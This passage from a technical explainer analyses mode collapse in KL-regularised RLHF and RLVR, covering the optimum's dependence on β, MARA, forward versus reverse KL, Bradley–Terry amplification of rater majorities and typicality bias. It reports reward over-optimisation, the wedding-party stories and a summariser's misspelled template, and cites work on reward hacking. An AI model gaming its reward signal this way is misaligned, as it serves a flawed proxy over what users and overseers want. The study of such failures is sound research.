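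In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the exponential turns the reward back into that probability, and the optimum is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. If the reference model gives two texts equal probability, and they have a 90% and an 80% chance of being inoffensive, their probabilities under the optimum are in the ratio 9 to 8.

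A smaller β raises those chances to the power 1/β, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence 1/β times. The 9-to-8 preference becomes about 3.2 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 130,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to one that treats the observation as absolute truth under a weak penalty.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty explains why RLHF can preserve the original model's fluency and diversity. That conclusion depends on β, and they acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance for choosing settings such as β. The Bayesian view does distinguish two possible failures: developers may specify a poor target distribution, or training may fail to reach a good one.

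### Comparing two answers

Dividing the optimum's probability for one answer by its probability for another cancels Z:

g(y₁)/g(y₂) = [q(y₁)/q(y₂)] × exp{[R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β}

The reference model's ratio is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. The table shows this factor for three gaps.

| β | Tied rewards | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
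| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only if the reward scales match. A reward model can also turn a small majority among raters into a large reward gap.

When two answers have the same reward, the factor is 1 at every β. Paris was twice as likely as Rome under the reference model, and it remains twice as likely at the optimum. Paris's share rises from 60% to 67% only because Paris and Rome divide Oslo's lost probability in the same two-to-one proportion. The exact optimum keeps the reference model's skew among tied answers but does not increase it. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so the optimum also keeps any skew that fine-tuning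 added.

Ties are normal in RLVR, where a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With a small β, the optimum is almost exactly the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Suppose the reference model uses algebra on half its attempts at a problem and geometry on the other half, and succeeds 90% of the time with algebra and 80% with geometry. After filtering, algebra's share of the solutions rises only from 50% to about 53%, and geometry makes up the rest.

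Removing the penalty is different from making it very small. As β approaches zero, the optimum in the travel example approaches a two-to-one split between Paris and Rome. At exactly zero, every split between them is equally good, so the objective no longer determines which one training reaches. This applies to Olmo 3's RLVR stage, which has no KL penalty.

### The case that the objective specifies collapse

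In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula as Korbak and colleagues but emphasise how narrow the optimum can be. They argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so even unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation would not prevent it. In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they add that this is true regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

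They identify two common conditions that produce a narrow optimum. The first is a weak penalty combined with varied rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times more likely than an alternative that had the same probability under the reference model.

The second condition is that answers have equal rewards but very different probabilities under the reference model. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, GX-Chen and colleagues found that when one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it was still 15 times as likely after training. β has no effect on the ratio between the probabilities of answers with equal rewards, so lowering it cannot make the rarer answer relatively more likely.

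The objective removes variety among good answers only in the first condition. In the second, the optimum is narrow because the reference model was already narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, many base models would count as collapsed before any post-training. Their argument shows that the objective doesn't correct an existing skew, but not why post-trained models are more skewed than the models they started from when rewards are tied.

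Between these two conditions, β can change which answer the optimum favours. Setting the ratio formula equal to 1 gives the condition for two answers to be equally likely:

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [ln q(y₁) − ln q(y₂)]

In one of their simulations, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as the second, which had a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives the two answers equal probability at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 0.15, the first answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the second, and at β = 0.1 the second is about 1.8 times as likely as the first. A developer could in principle find the β that makes two answers equally likely, but generally no single β does this for three or more.

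GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a language model. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, most runs earned almost the maximum reward, but all except one ended up giving only one number. Most gave 1, which was already the more likely answer from the original model.

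The exact optimum cannot fully explain this result. The two numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum has the same ratio of 1s to 2s for every seed and every β. Runs that settled on different numbers therefore cannot all have reached it. The runs that settled on 1 might be close to the optimum if the original model almost never chose 2, but GX-Chen and colleagues do not report that model's ratio. The other runs must have narrowed for some other reason, probably because of the training process itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the maximisation of expected reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

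Developers may also stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set KL distance from the reference. If training stops early, the model's outputs may be more varied than they would be at the optimum.

### Changing the target with MARA

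If the objective specifies a narrow target, one remedy is to specify a broader one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The developer first sets a reward threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the method picks an anchor, z, which is the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every good answer then receives a new reward:

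R′(y) = R(z) + β [ln q(z) − ln q(y)]

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels q(y), so every good answer has the same weight as the anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the travel example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, Paris is the anchor. Rome's reward rises by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, and the optimum becomes 48.5% Paris, 48.5% Rome and 3% Oslo. If the threshold were 0.9, all three would count as good and each would get a third of the probability. Differences in reward above the threshold therefore have no effect under MARA, and the developer has to decide which differences to ignore.

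On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model, on 10,000 English prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its answers. To compare MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, they generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored their quality with a different reward model.

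| Training | Quality score | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Both versions of MARA scored higher on quality and n-gram diversity than the standard methods. The evidence that MARA makes answers more diverse in meaning is weaker. The reverse-KL version had a small lead in the number of distinct answers, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so the lead could be chance. Embedding diversity fell below the starting model's under every method, and it was lowest for the reverse-KL version.

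The third test used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of text. The researchers added MARA to REINVENT, a leading reinforcement learning method for this purpose, and allowed 10,000 evaluations of the reward. The average number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one, which allowed only one type of chemical reaction. Measures of structural variety stayed about the same. The gain on the harder task depended on a training parameter. At another setting, REINVENT found more molecules without MARA (5,544) than with it (5,353).

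MARA equalises probability across individual strings rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. It also weakens the KL penalty for high-reward answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. If a reward model mistakenly gives strange text a high score, MARA would make the model more likely to produce that text, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would discourage it.

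A more familiar remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds η times the model's entropy to the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to:

q(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp[R(y)/(β+η)]

The exponent on q reduces the reference model's skew. If η equals β, for instance, Paris is 1.4 times as likely as Rome instead of twice. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over poor answers, and reward gaps still have an exponential effect.

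### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. With p as the trained model and q as the reference model, the usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the reference model's answers. A common view is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that minimizing it leads to a fit on one peak of a distribution, while minimizing forward KL leads to a fit that covers all of them.

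Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute RLVR's loss of variety to reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, approximates forward KL within each group of attempts at a problem. On a set of hard optimisation problems, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, measured against near-optimal solutions, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

The common view that reverse KL favours one mode while forward KL covers them all is correct when a model is too simple to match its target. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. If the model is flexible enough to match both peaks, either divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the model equals the target. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that language models are closer to this second case, so the shape of the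 target matters more than the direction of the KL.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also bases its argument on a narrow target. It treats standard RLVR as aiming at a distribution with all its probability on the highest-reward answer. A model that fit that distribution perfectly would give only that answer, whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL. DMPO also changes the target by pushing equally rewarded attempts in a group towards equal probability, whereas the KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. It then replaces forward KL with a squared error for numerical stability. DMPO's better scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the KL direction.

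Part of the confusion comes from the fact that two divergences are involved. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes, the penalty measures the distance from the reference model, which is different from the distance between the trained model and the optimum. Reversing the penalty changes the optimum itself. The objective becomes:

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

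At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so R(y) + β q(y)/p(y) must have the same value, Λ, for every answer. Solving for p gives the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

p(y) = β q(y) / [Λ − R(y)]

Λ is larger than the highest reward, and its exact value makes the probabilities sum to one.

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the condition on Λ is 0.05/(Λ − 1) + 0.05/Λ = 1, which gives Λ ≈ 1.0525. The better answer has a probability of about 95% under the forward penalty, compared with 99.995% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives it about 99.5%.

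With forward KL, the worse answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But the optimum is still heavily concentrated, and in this example the remaining 5% goes to an answer with no reward. Tied answers again keep the reference model's ratio, so a good answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare compared with an equally good one that it gives often.

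### What a nonzero probability guarantees

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. The method trains one model to write plausible but wrong steps in mathematical solutions, so that a reward model learns to catch them. The proof relies on an exponential always being positive, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too. The paper concludes from this that the model cannot collapse.

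The mathematics is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. The paper lists a penalty weight of 0.01 among its settings. At that weight, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the worse one has a probability of about 0.0045%. A user who drew a thousand answers would have about a 4% chance of seeing it at least once. Language models also normally give every token some probability, so text-davinci-002 would have passed a test for nonzero probability while giving one token more than 99%.

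Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, state the opposite result as a theorem. They group a model's attempts at a problem into strategies, sets of attempts that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the best strategy, though every strategy keeps some. The theorem also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

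By the ratio formula for KL, an answer with a probability of 1% under the reference model rises to at least 99% if its reward exceeds every other answer's by 9.2β. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.092 is enough.

The theorem assumes a single best strategy, so it doesn't cover ties. It also assigns a reward to each strategy as a whole, whereas RLVR rewards individual attempts. In the earlier example of algebra and geometry, when individual attempts are rewarded, the exact optimum is a split of about 53% to 47%, because every correct attempt earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues derive their strategy-level problem from how training updates act on groups of attempts, so their result partly describes how training proceeds.

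The KL penalty discourages some kinds of collapse more than others. If a model gives only answers of one type, but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, its penalty is β ln(1/s), where s is that type's share of the reference model's answers. At β = 0.01, a model that repeats one long story word for word incurs a penalty of 5 if the story's original probability was e⁻⁵⁰⁰. The penalty can be much smaller for a model that ends every story at a wedding party, as one OpenAI model did. If a fifth of the reference model's stories already ended that way, the penalty is only 0.016, and a slight reward advantage for weddings would outweigh it.

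## Reward models that turn small majorities into near-certainty

The gap between two answers' rewards, divided by β, determines how strongly the optimum favours the higher-reward one. In RLHF that gap comes from raters' votes, and raters often disagree. Even if a reward model exactly reproduces a 60/40 split among raters, training against it can produce a language model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

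### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score, R, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / {1 + exp[−(R(A) − R(B))]}

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. If a share v of raters prefer A, the best fit makes this formula equal to v, so the gap is:

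R(A) − R(B) = ln[v / (1 − v)]

An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 60/40 split gives ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Substituting the gap into the earlier formula for comparing two answers turns the logarithm back into odds:

g(A)/g(B) = [q(A)/q(B)] × [v / (1 − v)]^(1/β)

The table shows how often the optimal model gives answer A when the reference model favours neither answer.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
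|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the vote. At β = 0.1 it raises the odds to the tenth power, so 1.5 to 1 becomes about 58 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. It also proves that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the amplification doesn't require a separate reward model.

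The result changes if the reference model already produces one answer more often than the other. If it produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, and raters prefer A by 60/40, the optimal policy produces A 86% of the time even at β = 1. If the reference model instead produces B 80% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces A only 27% of the time, although most raters prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that to about 94%, because a weak penalty lets an exaggerated version of the raters' preference largely override the reference model's original split.

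Slocum and colleagues give an example of this making a model worse at solving problems. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, and a hard new problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that uses the two methods equally often, the chance is about 16%.

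### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the training objective causes the problem, and would do so even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. They focus more on the reference model than on small values of β. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost all the probability, the KL-penalised optimum tends to do the same, whatever the raters preferred. They call this extreme case preference collapse. They argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove it either.

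To see how common such imbalances are, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared the probabilities that their reference models gave to each. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. The finding is therefore weak evidence about opinions, since a long answer is one of countless ways to express the same view, and two exact texts can differ enormously in probability even when the views they express are equally common.

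Their remedy, preference matching, aims for a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R), which for two answers is the raters' split. They looked for a term F, depending only on the trained model's probability p for an answer, that would make this the optimum of:

Σ p(y) [R(y) + F(p(y))]

By the same reasoning as for the forward penalty, R + F(p) + p F′(p) has the same value for every answer at the maximum. Matching requires R to equal ln p plus a constant, which leaves:

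F(p) + p F′(p) = −ln p + constant

The left side is the derivative of p F(p). Integrating both sides and dividing by p gives:

F(p) = −ln p + C₁ + C₂/p

The constants don't affect the optimum, so F can be treated as −ln p, whose average over the model's answers is the entropy. Preference matching therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with the entropy weighted at exactly 1, and uses no reference model.

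Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the output close to natural language. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers may score them unreliably. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, this way, and its text had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the tokens in a text are, and a value that high indicates gibberish. The researchers therefore developed a conditional version that applies the entropy term only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

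They tested the conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of 112,000 training comparisons. Their main measure, preference matching divergence, is the KL divergence between the relative probabilities that the language model and the reward model give to two answers, so it is zero when those probabilities match exactly. The table shows the threshold that gave the best match in each case.

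| Model and β | Divergence, standard RLHF | Divergence, conditional matching | Entropy, standard RLHF | Entropy, conditional matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight improvements of 29% for Llama at β = 1 and 41% for OPT at β = 0.1. The OPT figure is harder to interpret because they divide the learned scores by β before using them as the reward. At β = 0.1, a learned split of 60/40 becomes a target of 98/2, so a model that closely matches the target does not closely match the raters. At β = 1, the improvement for OPT was 24%.

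Conditional matching produced lower entropy than standard RLHF in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold, which is a bigger problem for using it to cure mode collapse. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on text above the threshold. Its answers were also much longer, which complicates the comparison. Still, in these experiments the method matched the reward model more closely without increasing variety.

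Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model and add the entropy bonus described in the previous section, with a far larger weight than is normal in reinforcement learning. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, α is the total weight on entropy (β + η in the earlier notation), and the optimum raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an 80/20 reference model and a 60/40 vote give an optimum of 63/37.

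They compared this method with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name and the same family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β increased variety by a similar amount, with much less damage to the text.

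Quality fell when α was large, and the best results came from settings between standard DPO and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may explain this. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time. If many of those disagreements were mistakes, exaggerating the majority would cancel some of them out, as a majority vote does.

### What a single score loses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers classified a sample of these disagreements by hand. Most involved matters of taste, such as length, format or technical depth, or a vague request, with each answer based on a reasonable reading of it. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of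 the sampled disagreements in the two datasets. This suggests that much of the minority vote is information about what people want rather than noise.

When training reward models, developers often replace annotators' individual votes with the majority's choice, which makes a three-to-two vote look the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and others on every individual label. Both kinds preferred one answer about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

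The reward models favored one answer even when most raters had called the pair a tie. On the first dataset, the model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer in these pairs an average win probability of 0.66, and training on every label lowered that to 0.58. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, a win probability of 0.66 would become a 99.9% to 0.1% split between the answers, and 0.58 would become 96% to 4%. The earlier calculation assumed a perfectly accurate reward model, so the narrowing could be worse in practice.

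A reward model that fits the votes perfectly still doesn't capture why people voted as they did. A 60/40 split could come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who barely care and choose almost at random. Both produce the same reward gap of 0.41. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that gives advice on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the poorer students badly.

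Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. With more than two answers, the top-ranked answer may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A averages 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B averages 70%, the highest of the three. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, B's score ends up about 0.3 above A's. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 95% of the time, although most raters prefer A.

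Some sets of preferences don't fit any scores. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences contain no such cycle, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Cycles don't necessarily cause collapse. In this example, symmetry gives all three answers the same score, so the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model.

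*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model trained on pooled preferences learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. The paper's impossibility theorem sets a minimum on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best model for a given group. This minimum is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored the minority's preference for short text, although a review can be both positive and short.

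They propose learning a separate reward model for each group and training the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This addresses fairness more than variety, because a model that always wrote the same short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

The case against a single reward function is therefore strong as an argument about whose preferences a model serves. It explains which answer the model favours, and sometimes why that answer is the wrong one. But the model gives that answer with near-certainty mainly because it was optimised with a small β.

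### The wedding-party model

A reward model can also cause collapse by scoring some kinds of text too highly. The wedding-party case, mentioned earlier, is probably the best-known example. The only account of it is an anecdote that the researcher Paul Christiano told janus, who retold it in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. While Christiano was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. They used only prompts from a fiction dataset, and whichever prompt they gave the model, the story ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

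janus noted that this attractor was global, whereas text-davinci-002 settled into different stock answers for different kinds of prompt. Christiano explained the difference by what each model had been trained to do. The aim for text-davinci-002 was to address the user's request, so different prompts favoured different answers. The sentiment model's reward depended only on how positive the text was. Christiano thought the sentiment predictor was weak and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began.

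A second case in the same post suggests that a global habit can appear even when the reward depends on the prompt. OpenAI had over-optimised a summarising model against a reward model trained on human judgements. Its summaries of different posts all followed one peculiar template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". The content still varied with the post, because the reward depended on whether a summary fitted its source. But the reward model presumably also gave higher scores to summaries that used the template, whatever the post was about. Christiano's explanation extends to this case, since any feature that raises the score regardless of the prompt can spread to every answer.

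### Whether better reward models would cure collapse

A better reward model would probably have prevented the misspelled template and might have kept the stories from all ending in weddings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes such failures partly to reward models that learn spurious correlations and give a single, overconfident score. But even a reward model that measured sentiment perfectly would have to rank weddings against births and reunions, and with a weak enough penalty the language model would write only about whichever ranked highest.

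More accurate predictions of raters' votes would not help either, because an exact 60/40 prediction already produces the 98% in the table. A deeper limitation, which Christiano pointed out, is that the reward model scores one answer at a time. A rater who sees a single 7 in reply to a request for a random number has no reason to mark it down. The problem is visible only across many replies, which the score can't reflect. Christiano thought RLHF could still arrive at a sensible random strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

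Reward models could preserve more variety if they treated contested answers as ties instead of predicting the majority's choice. The optimal policy would then keep the reference model's proportions among those answers, including any skew. Zhang and colleagues took a step in this direction with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, improving AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scoring contested answers as ties would require great precision, however, because any remaining gap between their scores has to be small compared with β.

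Siththaranjan and colleagues also predict a distribution of scores, and they used it to mark down answers on which raters' standards conflicted. This made their reward model much less likely to give the higher score to answers that comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same method could reduce variety by favouring answers that nobody dislikes.

In Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, the developer rather than the reward model decides how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. A language model classifies each answer by the perspective it expresses, so the target applies to views and not to exact wordings. In their experiments, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while raising the reward on another. Within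 each perspective, however, the optimum is the same as in ordinary RLHF, so a model could express two opposing views equally often and still word each of them the same way every time.

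## Human raters' preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text among answers of equal merit. Preference training would then make the base model's most common answers even more common. If votes on equally good answers were random, training would sometimes make rare answers more common instead. Training with a weak penalty can turn a 60/40 vote into a near-certain answer, and typicality bias would help explain which answer gets the 60%.

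In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues call this bias a fundamental and pervasive driver of mode collapse. They consider it more basic than flaws in the reward model or the optimisation, because it would remain even if both were perfect. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data wouldn't remove it either. The 2025 paper says that the bias "may still drive" collapse under perfect conditions, while a blog post by Zhang, Yu and colleagues says that it will.

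The hypothesis draws on several ideas from cognitive psychology. The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like things more as they encounter them more often. Processing fluency is how easily people take something in, and they tend to judge material that is easy to take in as truer and better. According to schema congruity theory, people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, which makes things seem more likely when they come to mind easily.

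Annotators who decide quickly may be especially likely to prefer typical text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track annotators' reading as they compared pairs of responses. They often chose before they had finished reading, and skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. However, the study did not measure typicality, and annotators may have stopped reading some responses because those responses were plainly worse.

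### How the bias sharpens the optimum

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the base model's log-probability, since pretraining fits that model to an enormous body of text. They write the reward as:

R(y) = U(y) + α ln q(y) + ε

Here U(y) is the answer's true usefulness, q(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers has the higher reward.

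The optimum under the KL penalty is proportional to q(y) exp(R(y)/β). Substituting the new reward gives:

q(y) × exp[U(y)/β] × exp[(α/β) ln q(y)]

The last factor is q(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the first gives:

g(y) ∝ q(y)^γ × exp[U(y)/β], where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so it cancels. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to the power γ, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/γ to whole answers instead of single tokens.

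Suppose the base model gives four equally useful jokes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30, so the first joke's probability becomes 0.16/0.30, or 53%. With α = 0.57, one of the paper's estimates, and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the first joke's probability becomes 87%.

| γ | First joke | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective number |
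|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.5 |

Typicality bias can add to the skew among equally useful answers because it gives the more typical ones a higher reward. Without it, the KL-penalised optimum keeps answers with equal reward in their original proportions. In the earlier travel example, Paris was twice as likely as Rome and had the same reward. With typicality bias at α = 0.57, about 60% of raters would prefer Paris, and at β = 0.1 the optimum would produce Paris 104 times as often as Rome.

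A rare answer can still overcome the bias if it is sufficiently better. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum when:

U(y₂) − U(y₁) = (α + β) [ln q(y₁) − ln q(y₂)]

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the fourth joke must score 0.93 higher in usefulness than the first to become as common, compared with 0.14 without the bias. This means about 72% of unbiased raters would have to prefer it to the first, instead of 53%.

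The amount of narrowing depends on the ratio of α to β. At β = 1, an α of 0.57 raises the first joke's share only from 40% to 48%, so the paper's "may" is more accurate than the blog post's "will".

The derivation also uses q for two different things, the base model that measures typicality and the reference model in the KL penalty, which is usually the model after SFT. If b(y) is the base model's probability and q(y) the reference model's, the optimum becomes:

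g(y) ∝ q(y) × b(y)^(α/β) × exp[U(y)/β]

The bias pulls the model towards outputs that the base model produces often, which usually narrows its output but can occasionally widen it. For example, suppose the reference model produces one joke twice as often as another, while the base model produces the second twice as often as the first. If α equals β, the optimal model produces both jokes equally often.

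### Estimating the bias

To test the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that used the difference between the paired answers' averages to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

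The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A lead of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, which raised its chance from 50% to about 59%. This effect is clear but moderate, and The Decoder overstated it in *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* by reporting that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer.

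A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for the difference in correctness. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but a lead of one standard deviation in typicality now multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.8. The answers in the larger set must therefore have been about twice as far apart in typicality, possibly because bad answers contain text that is hard to predict. In that case, typicality partly reflects quality.

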